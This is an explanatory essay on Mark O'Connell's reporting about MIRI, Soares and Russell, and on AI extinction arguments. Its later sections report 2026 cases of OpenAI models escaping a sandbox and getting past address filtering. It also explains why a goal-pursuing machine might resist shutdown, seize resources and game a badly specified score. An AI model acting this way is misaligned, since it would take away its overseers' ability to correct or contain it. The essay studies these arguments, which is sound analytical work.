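# Mark O'Connell on MIRI, Nate Soares and AI existential risk in "To Be a Machine"

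## The book, the chapter and how O'Connell reported it

"To Be a Machine" is a book of reportage by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, a movement that aims to overcome human limits, including death, with technology. Granta in London and Doubleday in New York published it in 2017. It won the Wellcome Book Prize in 2018 and the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature in 2019, and its American publisher, Penguin Random House, says it was also shortlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize. Many of the people in it hope to live for ever, or nearly so. Some run a facility in Arizona that stores the frozen dead, and others implant sensors under their own skin or are trying to copy the human mind into a computer.

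One chapter is instead about people who think engineers may build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and who fear that it will wipe out humanity. O'Connell went to Berkeley, California, to meet two of them. Nate Soares had just begun to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to prevent such an outcome. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI. "Superintelligence", a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the background to both conversations.

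Slate published O'Connell's adaptation of the chapter, *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, in February 2017. It begins with how he became interested in the subject, then describes his meetings with Soares and Russell, and ends with his own divided verdict.

### A literary critic among engineers

In an interview with Gaffney (2017), *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, O'Connell described himself as a literary critic with a doctorate in English and "no real grounding in science at all". In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he recalled feeling, while writing the book, that he was the last person who should write it, because he could react to a claim instinctively but lacked the skills to analyse the argument. He later decided that the subject might need a literary sensibility more than an expert one. That view is reasonable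 for much of the book, but it is riskier in the chapter on AI, where the main dispute is over how a machine that nobody has built would behave, and a reporter who can't check the reasoning has to rely on how convincing the speaker seems.

O'Connell had first written about transhumanists years earlier, for a small Dublin magazine. He told The Millions that a New Yorker journalist, Steve Coll, had described to him a party of early Google employees, rich in their early thirties, who wanted to stay alive long enough to spend the money. The book grew out of the birth of his son, which left him preoccupied with how fragile people are. The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists* quotes him as saying that he is not a transhumanist but has "a basic sympathy with its premise", that human existence as we receive it is a poor design.

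O'Connell reported the book by visiting people in person. In Michigan Public's *'To Be A Machine' Digs Into The Meaning Of Humanity* (2017), Jason Heller compares it to a travelogue, with O'Connell tracking down transhumanists in their own surroundings and playing up his position as an outsider. Jonathan Beckman, in the Literary Review, thought too many chapters followed a formula in which O'Connell questions a man with strange beliefs, has a small epiphany about being human, finds the man even stranger and takes comfort in his own baby son. But Beckman praised O'Connell for treating his subjects fairly.

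The philosopher John Gray was harder on O'Connell's method. Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, enjoyed the book but complained that O'Connell never explains why he keeps a distance from his subjects, as though reporting his feelings were enough to justify his doubts. Gray was writing about the transhumanists' attitude to ageing and death, but his complaint partly fits the AI chapter too. In the Slate adaptation, O'Connell lets Soares and Russell make their case at some length and responds mostly by describing his own changing moods. He does report feeling drawn towards their case as well as away from it, and he told The Millions that he had wanted to be won over.

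### Why a book about defeating death has a chapter on extinction

People who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it both believe that humans can build a machine much cleverer than themselves. Many of them also expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI improves AI. The resulting machine might cure every disease and find a way to keep minds running without bodies, but it might also have no use for the people who made it. O'Connell told Gaffney that a great many transhumanists, despite their optimism, have a "very sort of visceral fear" of artificial intelligence. Soares looked forward to running his own mind on something other than a brain, but he expected AI to kill him before he could.

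The two ideas also share a history, so the chapter on extinction is more closely tied to the rest of the book than it seems. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was studying threats to human survival by 2001, according to a profile of him, *The Misfit Prodigy*. In their history of the field that studies such threats, Beard and Torres (2024) say its first phase rested on an openly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. According to Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the first major project at Bostrom's Oxford institute, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI safety became a major focus only after 2010. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for years, appears elsewhere in O'Connell's book as an advocate of uploading minds.

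O'Connell could never get behind the Singularity, by which he mainly means the merger of human and machine. "Temperamentally and philosophically, I was and am a pessimist," he writes, and a story in which human ingenuity destroys the species "appealed to my fatalistic disposition". He leaned this way before he met anyone. But he told Gaffney that he was fairly sceptical of the idea of AI wiping us out, and that when he thought about the future he couldn't see past the effects of climate change.

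### The famous worriers

A run of newspaper warnings about AI, often printed beside a picture of the robot from the Terminator films, caught O'Connell's attention. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had called AI "our greatest existential threat" and its development "summoning the demon". In August 2014 Musk tweeted his hope that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The investor Peter Thiel thought people worried far too much about climate change and far too little about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in the Independent that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Bill Gates could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

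O'Connell found it remarkable that such talk came from "the very people who personify our culture's reverence for machines" and not from Luddites or religious doomsayers. The observation has some force, since people seldom warn against what they admire and profit from, but it does little to show whether the warnings are true. O'Connell partly concedes this when he grants that the men he quotes may not have been experts in AI "as such", only very clever and well informed about science.

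The adaptation does not mention better evidence that existed at the time. HuffPost's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* reported in 2015 that Russell had drafted an open letter urging research to "maximize the societal benefit of AI", and that hundreds of leading scientists had signed it. Signers did not necessarily expect extinction, but the letter showed that the concern reached well beyond a few celebrities. Musk followed it in January 2015 with $10 million for the research. In VICE's *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems*, Max Read complained that Musk and Thiel come up "over and over" in O'Connell's book while their reasons for giving money go almost unexamined.

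### Four institutes

O'Connell was also struck that whole organisations worked on the problem. He names four:

- MIRI, the institute that Soares ran. O'Connell places it "at Berkeley", which might suggest a university department, but it is an independent body in the city.
- The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which Bostrom founded in 2005. It had about 40 staff at its peak.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, which opened in 2012. An administrator from the Oxford institute, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director.
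- The Future of Life Institute in Boston, whose scientific advisers included Musk, Hawking, the geneticist George Church and, "for some reason", the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman.

The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a long conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. He writes as an insider and warns that his account is not unbiased.

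These organisations and their famous supporters knew one another well. The Future of Life Institute identifies Musk, Soares, Russell, Bostrom, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh in the group photograph from its 2015 conference. Several of the people involved had discussed AI risk in person, though a reader of the chapter may take its four institutes and four celebrities as eight independent sources of warning.

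### Two definitions of existential risk

All four institutes worked on what they called existential risk. O'Connell explains the term as "the risk of absolute annihilation of the species" and contrasts it with "mere catastrophes like climate change or nuclear war or global pandemics". Bostrom's definition is wider, covering human extinction and also anything that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Sandberg similarly describes the Oxford institute's subject as the ways humanity could go extinct too early or "lose its long-term potential".

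If machines took control of the Earth and kept a few million people alive, with no prospect that they or their descendants would ever again decide anything important, Bostrom's definition would count this as an existential risk, but O'Connell's would not, because the species would not have been annihilated. The difference affects how to read a sentence in the adaptation, where O'Connell writes that an intelligence explosion would end the era of human dominance and "very possibly" human existence. Only the end of human existence is an existential risk on his definition, while the end of human dominance could also be one on Bostrom's, depending on what sort of future people had left.

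O'Connell's contrast also confuses causes with outcomes. A nuclear war that killed everyone would meet his own definition, and so would a bad enough pandemic. The Oxford institute took both seriously. It had a team working on biological dangers, and it named a seminar room after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom many credit with averting an accidental nuclear war in 1983. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes. "Superintelligence" began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk and outgrew it. Leaving out nuclear war and pandemics makes the institutes seem odder, because they appear to have only one exotic fear.

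The word "mere" has some basis. Researchers in this field consider extinction far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. O'Connell knew this reasoning. In the interview on the Penguin Random House site, he says that transhumanists give unborn people the same moral weight as living ones and think plenty of people are already working on climate change. He adds that he finds it hard to care about people who will be born in a hundred years. In the Slate adaptation, Soares says that AI risk is "dramatically underserved" compared with climate change. The adaptation leaves out the argument about future generations, so readers never learn the main reason some people treat nuclear war as the lesser worry.

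The narrower definition is less of a problem for the interviews, because Soares and Russell discussed with O'Connell an outcome in which everybody dies, and both definitions cover that.

### What the adaptation leaves out

Where reviewers quote the same scenes from the book, the wording matches the adaptation almost exactly. VICE describes Soares in his "Nate the Great" T-shirt saying that AI is what will kill him. Nicole Clark's review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell*, quotes a passage about a machine told to eliminate cancer that differs from the adaptation by only a word or two.

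Clark also quotes a passage that did not appear in Slate. She reports that Russell complained that the media had sensationalised work on AI safety. O'Connell thought the complaint weak, since it is hard to exaggerate a claim that the whole human race might die. His retort is good, and fair about the stakes, but a newspaper can still misdescribe a danger without exaggerating its size. Russell told O'Connell that the problem was people failing to say clearly what they want, which is very different from the killer robot in the picture.

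According to Gray, the book also describes a conference at Google's headquarters, attended by Thiel and Musk, where people who hoped to escape death met supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its early work included comparing charities, and one of its organisations found that malaria bed nets were a far better use of money than small loans to the poor. The movement also became an early supporter of work on AI risk. Gray says that some of those present at the conference, including Bostrom, believed AI could threaten human survival. He doesn't say which chapter this scene is in.

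The event was almost certainly Effective Altruism Global, held at Google's campus in Mountain View from July 31 to August 2, 2015. Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) gives those dates. *EA Global Videos* (2015), an index of the talks, lists a panel on superintelligence moderated by Daniel Dewey of the Oxford institute. The panelists were Musk, the best known of the billionaires worried about AI; Bostrom, who wrote "Superintelligence"; and O'Connell's two Berkeley interviewees, Soares and Russell.

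Thiel's presence is doubtful. The index does not list him as a speaker. Commenters in a forum thread, DPiepgrass (2022), *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*, say he addressed earlier meetings of the movement in 2013 and 2014. One commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, adds that Thiel broke with the movement after 2014 and stopped giving money to MIRI because he no longer shared its pessimism about AI. Thiel may have come to Google as an ordinary guest, or Gray may have merged two events. If Gaensbauer is right, Thiel, one of the four famous people worried about AI in O'Connell's chapter, had changed his mind before the book came out.

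Another reporter at Google that weekend, Dylan Matthews of Vox, left uneasy. He called the superintelligence panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, a phrase that The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* quoted. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the danger from AI. Matthews suspected that computer scientists had talked one another into believing that computer science would save the world. Members of the movement replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that effective altruism had always been about challenging received wisdom, though they thought his criticisms deserved to be taken seriously.

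## What Nate Soares told O'Connell, and how it has held up

O'Connell probably visited MIRI in the summer or autumn of 2015. Soares was in his mid-twenties and had left a well-paid job as a software engineer at Google the year before. In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that June, Soares wrote that he had taken over as executive director the previous week. The Slate adaptation quotes little more than 200 of his words. O'Connell paraphrases the rest of his argument, often in language that Soares is unlikely to have used.

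### The conversation in order

Soares began by tapping his skull and saying that, for now, a human being can run only on "this quantity of meat". O'Connell reports that Soares looked forward to running on something else once superintelligence arrived, but the published text gives no reason to think this possible. Soares had given one in an essay that July, MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). Brains are physical systems, he wrote, so a computer could in principle reproduce the way a brain turns inputs into outputs. He added that whether a computer could also have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, didn't matter because he was writing about the ability to solve problems. That is fair if the question is whether machines can outthink people. But qualia matter more to someone who hopes to live on as a program, since a copy that solved problems as he did but felt nothing would be little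 use to him.

Soares went on to say, again in O'Connell's paraphrase, that building a superintelligence would mean handing all later scientific and technological progress to the machine. O'Connell adds hopes he had heard across the technology world, such as cures for the great diseases, and his own comparison of the whole prospect to God returning as software. In the essay, Soares argued more plainly that engineers often build machines that beat animals at a chosen task, as cars beat horses at carrying people, and that a machine designed for research could do the same to scientists. He considered the objection that research must wait for physical experiments, however fast the researcher thinks. He found it hard to believe that people thinking a thousand times faster would fail to outdo an ordinary team, since they could speed up many experiments and invent better tools. He offered no calculation,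 and critics of his later work still raise the objection.

O'Connell quotes Soares as saying that once there are things smarter than humans, people will find the future very hard to predict, as a chimp does in a world with humans in it. Soares defines the Singularity as "the point past which you expect you can't see", whereas O'Connell mainly means the merger of human and machine. Soares's definition is only a claim about the limits of foresight, so someone could find the merger repellent, as O'Connell does, and still expect the Singularity in Soares's sense. A reader who applies O'Connell's definition to the interview will think Soares is describing something he hopes for.

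The chimp comparison is a real argument, if only by analogy, but it doesn't fit well with what Soares says next. O'Connell doesn't ask how Soares knows that everybody dies at a point nobody can see past. Soares later answered, in the book he wrote with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people can foresee the outcome without foreseeing the method. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes their example of the Aztecs facing guns. The example explains why the method might be a surprise, but Soares still needs a separate reason to expect the outcome to be bad.

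The reason given in the interview is that a superintelligence might regard people as raw material. O'Connell puts this in his own words and gives no argument for it. In the July essay, Soares imagined a machine that collects stamps and does not care whether the matter it turns into stamps came from "dirt" or "money" or "people". The machine could act on that indifference only if it had enough of an advantage to take what it wanted instead of trading for it. Soares called the claim that it would have this advantage the most uncertain of his four, though he still expected the answer to be a clear "yes". The published interview does not include this reservation.

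There he says instead that AI is "the shit that's going to kill me", and that it will kill "all of us". He gives no date, but the essay loosely estimates that human-level machines would probably arrive within a century, and superintelligence perhaps within a few decades and almost surely within a century or two. To kill a man then in his twenties, AI would have to arrive towards the early end of that range.

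Soares finished with the two claims that are easiest to check. He said that hardly anyone was working on the problem, and that with more publicity and a few quick advances, researchers in the field would take it seriously. Without people like him pushing, he said, the "default path" was doom.

### Fewer than ten people

Soares told O'Connell that the world was putting thousands of person-years and billions of dollars into developing AI, while fewer than ten people worked full-time on making it safe, four of them in his building. He used nearly the same words about money and person-years in the July essay, which MIRI published during a fundraiser. On the forum in June he had written "person-hours", but a handful of people work thousands of hours in a year, so this must be a slip.

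Soares's figure for his own building holds up. In June, he wrote that MIRI had three people on its research team and that a fourth would join in August. If Soares was counting that team, O'Connell visited in August or later.

The worldwide figure depends on what counts as safety work. When a forum user asked whether anyone outside MIRI was working directly on the problem, Soares replied that he knew of nobody else working on a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. If research on confining an AI or making its algorithms easier to inspect also counted, he said, there would soon be "lots of people", because the Future of Life Institute was about to hand out grants. Elsewhere in the session he named two researchers outside MIRI, Stuart Russell and Stuart Armstrong, who were working on the central problems. Fewer than ten was therefore a defensible count of a narrow group, and Soares expected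 the wider field to grow quickly. The count was his own, and he ran an institute that depended on donors who cared about neglected causes.

It is badly out of date now. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review of Soares's book for Asterisk magazine, describes a thriving field of safety researchers, many of whom disagree with MIRI. The work may still be neglected, though, because Soares was complaining about the ratio of safety work to AI development, and spending on building AI has also grown enormously.

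### The laboratories slow down

Soares was "somewhat optimistic" that, if he and others raised awareness, "a couple more rapid steps" in AI would make people much more worried and wake the field up. The rapid steps came with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that powered ChatGPT. MIRI wrote in its 2024 mission and strategy update that they were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 US Senate forum by asking the guests, including MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought a doomsday was, and MIRI had not predicted anything like that.

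Soares was right that people would worry. It took longer to find out whether the worry would change what laboratories did, and the best test so far came in 2026.

OpenAI slowed down first, in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

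It happened again a month later, on 20 September. An AI agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that the safeguards added after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By November OpenAI had a fuller scheme. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and further protections once the public does.

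Both of OpenAI's pauses followed something going wrong. Anthropic's delay is closer to what Soares had hoped for, because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its goals match what people intend.

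*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how far Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI. The median from the group's model was only two to three days, which the group thought slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the company kept learning how to build stronger systems. The group preferred Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on the next. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

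In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He takes the danger seriously and runs one of the companies building the technology. Soares's prediction did not allow for this combination, because he assumed that people who recognised the problem would work on safety. Some of them went on to build AI. According to the reviewer in Transformer, Greg Brockman was an avid reader of Yudkowsky before he co-founded OpenAI, and Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major backer.

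### MIRI's move from research to advocacy

MIRI began by trying to build the smarter-than-human AI it now wants to stop. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about such AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. After looking into it, he decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people interested in AI risks, and from 2013 it concentrated on mathematical theory.

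That theory was at an early stage when O'Connell visited. Soares wrote on the forum that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to program a machine to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. MIRI started a more practical, engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

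MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan, and by the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was public communication and policy. It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median expectation was that human-level AI was nine years away. The public and politicians had also taken the warnings better than expected. Gretta Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed worse. In the strategy document, one colleague dissented, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that it should keep a substantial focus there.

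Soares's position has changed less than it seems. In June 2015 a forum user asked him which work on existential risk people were neglecting most, and he answered policy and international coordination. He saw only two routes to a good outcome: an aligned AI strong enough to prevent dangerous ones, or a very large amount of global coordination. He thought both looked hard but slightly preferred the first. He and his colleagues tried it for years without success, and now he is trying the second. He no longer hopes that AI researchers will recognize the danger on their own, and wants governments to stop them.

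Soares also still wants to run on something other than meat, but he would now like that to happen before superintelligence arrives. In O'Connell's account, a new body for the mind was a reward that superintelligence would bring. Soares and Yudkowsky now think humanity should first improve human minds, perhaps by uploading them to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

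Soares, by then MIRI's president, and Yudkowsky published their book of that name in September 2025. They argue that companies grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose what it will end up wanting. They also argue that a superintelligence would want strange things and be able to get them, and that humanity would have only one chance to give it the right goals. They therefore call for an international halt by treaty. An international authority would monitor any group of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, publishing research into more efficient AI would be illegal, and countries would bomb data centres if necessary to enforce the treaty.

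Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, thought the book failed to make its case. In her reading, its certainty depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI weaker than people to AI far beyond them. The book barely mentions this assumption and does not defend it. If progress is more continuous, she argued, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and will have more than one try. She also complained that the authors had reached the same conclusions in 2008, when they imagined quite different machines. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff.

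Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book at greater length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title uses the book's initials. He pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their disaster scenario around an AI that cannot improve itself much until people have already lost control. He agreed that practice on weaker systems would help, but he compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have plenty of relevant experience and still get only one attempt.

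In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had gone too far in tying the book to an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book's story needed a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biologists had told her that the engineering in such stories would need many rounds of slow experiments. Soares had dismissed much the same objection in 2015. She wrote that she would have agreed with a book that claimed an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying.

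That puts the two sides closer together than their tone suggests, and I would not call the remaining gap small.

A high chance of extinction is reason enough for alarm, but the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents extinction as certain. For that to be true, any superintelligent machine must be able to defeat humanity, which was the claim Soares held least firmly in 2015.

They also disagreed about the economic cost of a halt. Collier wrote that the limit on chips would "tank the global economy". Harms replied by citing the book's online supplement. According to the supplement, one leading chip costs around $30,000, few people own any, and everyone could keep using the AI tools they already have. People would give up future gains under such a ban, which is different from becoming poorer.

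The reviewer in Transformer found the core arguments fairly intuitive and the prose "unbearably smug", and thought the authors used too little of the growing evidence that their fears were starting to come true. The reviewer's more serious complaint was that they never properly explain why a machine with different goals would exterminate people, given that humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied in the comments with a link to the authors' supplement, which discusses the similar case of horses, and added that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of all primate species. People clear forests for timber and farmland even though they mostly have nothing against monkeys.

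## The argument that a capable machine could kill everyone by following its goal

In the argument O'Connell heard in Berkeley, the machine is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them. He noticed a hardback of the argument's best-known source, Bostrom's "Superintelligence", on Soares's desk. In the Slate adaptation, O'Connell summarizes the book in a single clause, writing that it imagines, among other apocalyptic scenarios, an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the entire planet into paperclips and the facilities for producing them.

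This is a fair summary of the paperclip example, but the example sounds silly on its own. A reader will wonder why anything so clever would care about paperclips, and why it would need the whole planet. Bostrom had answered both questions in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), two years before the book came out.

### Why a clever machine might care about paperclips

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named after the two axes of a graph, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very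 complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The idea feels wrong partly because the most intelligent beings we know are people, and people are much alike. Bostrom considers even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill very similar when compared with the full range of minds that could exist. Someone who has met only human minds will expect curiosity and kindness to grow with intelligence, as Yudkowsky did when he founded MIRI.

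The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't predict which goals real machines will have. Bostrom thinks, though, that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

### Why it would want the whole planet

Bostrom's second claim is that machines with very different goals will have the same intermediate goals. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop anyone from altering their goals. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

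Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. A paperclip machine could value its own survival in the same way. If someone switches it off, it will make no more paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to stop its makers from giving it a better goal, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

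The same reasoning applies to resources. Matter and energy can become paperclips, but they can also become faster computers, spare copies of the machine and defences around it, so even a machine that only calculates the digits of pi could use the resources of more than one planet. Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." O'Connell reports that Soares feared a machine that would treat people as raw material, but he leaves out this argument for why it would.

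Bostrom attaches conditions that popular versions of his argument often omit. His case for limitless expansion concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rival and has the technology to expand easily. Without that technology, gathering more resources might not be worth the effort, and he admits that nobody fully understands how several competing superintelligences would behave. The conclusion therefore depends on the machine having a great advantage in power as well as a bad goal.

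The adaptation's most serious omission is self-protection. Omohundro and Bostrom both think a computer that was working perfectly would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. O'Connell asks early on whether existential risk means something like "2001: A Space Odyssey", in which a malfunctioning computer does this. He then turns to his interviews, and a reader will probably conclude that such behavior is just a film plot.

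### Wiener, Midas and the order to end cancer

Soon after O'Connell arrived at his office, Russell showed him a passage from a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in once it has started, its users had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Russell said he had not come across a clearer statement of the problem.

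Wiener warned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose and act too fast for people to correct it. Omohundro's argument makes correction look even harder, because a machine that protects its goal might resist it even when people have plenty of time.

Russell also told O'Connell that he got "a lot of mileage" out of King Midas. Midas wanted to be able to turn things into gold when he chose, but the power he asked for worked on everything he touched, and he lost his food, his drink and his child. O'Connell tells the story well and sees that it isn't about greed. In Ovid's version, though, the god takes pity on Midas and lets him wash the gift away in a river, whereas Wiener was worried about mistakes that nobody can undo.

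The example that readers of the chapter are most likely to remember is of a very powerful AI told to eliminate cancer once and for all. It concludes that the most effective method is to obliterate every species that could develop the disease. O'Connell doesn't quote Russell here, so it isn't clear whose example it is. The words "once and for all" make the instruction so deadly, because killing today's patients would end only today's cases, and new ones would appear for as long as there were animals with dividing cells. O'Connell adds that the machine would have no reason to think it had failed. This shows that he understands the argument, since the machine would have succeeded by the only measure anyone gave it.

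### Why the best score can be a disaster

The adaptation gives no reason to expect this result in general. Russell had published one in November 2014, in *Of myths and moonshine*. Suppose that *n* variables describe a situation and a machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. According to Russell (2014), the machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. It will give up any amount of something outside its objective for the smallest gain in something the objective includes.

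In an invented example, a hospital with 1,000 cancer patients asks a machine to choose a plan using one of two scores. The first score counts only the patients who still have cancer at the end of the year, and lower is better. The second subtracts that count from the number of patients alive, and higher is better.

| Plan | Patients alive | Still have cancer | First score (lower wins) | Second score (higher wins) |
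|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treatment | 850 | 250 | 250 | 600 |
| New drug | 960 | 60 | 60 | 900 |
| Kill every patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Killing everyone ranks highest on the first score. The second score fixes this, and the new drug ranks highest with 900. But suppose the machine finds a fourth plan, a treatment that destroys every tumour and leaves all 1,000 patients alive but permanently unconscious. That plan scores 1,000 and beats the drug. The hospital could add a term for consciousness, but the machine might then find a plan that cures the cancer patients by taking every nurse from the other wards.

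The machine's ability matters as much as the score. A weak program that could find only the first two plans would choose the new drug under either score, and the hospital would have no sign that its instructions were flawed. The flaw in the first score does no harm until a program can find the third plan and carry it out, so a good record with weak systems is limited evidence of how strong ones will behave.

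The essay *Edge instantiation* makes a similar point about an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. The highest-scoring plan makes each smiling face as tiny as it can be, to fit in more of them. The essay argues that this happens because the highest-scoring plan systematically tends to lie at an extreme, not because of bad luck with an ambiguous word.

Russell's "often" matters because a machine has no reason to touch a neglected variable that has no connection with its score. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* also questions whether his claim holds when the goal is an ordinary value instead of the largest or smallest possible. A factory that must make a normal number of widgets seems safer than one that must make as many as it can. Bostrom answers this kind of hope with the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has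 made them, it can keep checking that there are 32, because it can never be completely certain. If acquiring extra resources has no drawback for it, it has a reason to go on acquiring them for more tests. This reply works only for a machine that values any increase in certainty, however small, and a designer could try to build one that stops when it is sure enough.

### Russell's remedy

O'Connell reports Russell as saying that people needed to define exactly and unambiguously what they wanted from the technology. The hospital example suggests that this plan is hopeless, and Russell's later remedy doesn't depend on it. You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarises Russell's 2019 book "Human Compatible" as arguing that nobody can ever specify human objectives completely, so engineers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that treat what people want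 as something to learn.

Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts if it isn't sure whether the hospital cares about patients being conscious. If a doctor reaches for the off switch, the machine can take that as evidence that it has misunderstood, so letting the doctor press the switch serves its purpose. A paperclip machine has no reason to ask or to allow the shutdown, because it is certain about what matters. The remedy therefore addresses both the badly chosen goal and the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro predicted.

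Russell's proposal leaves hard questions open. People want incompatible things and often act against their own wishes, so a machine that learns from their behaviour may learn the wrong lesson. The doctor's objection will carry weight only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. Air Mail's *The View from Here* says that Russell has recommended a fairly straightforward change of approach since the 1990s and that hardly anyone listened. Readers of the adaptation will learn about the problem and the impossible-sounding demand for perfect clarity, but not that Russell came to propose a way round it.

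### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

When O'Connell was reporting, many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), partly because AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". The objection about doors is weaker now, but another objection, which applies directly to the cancer story, has held up better.

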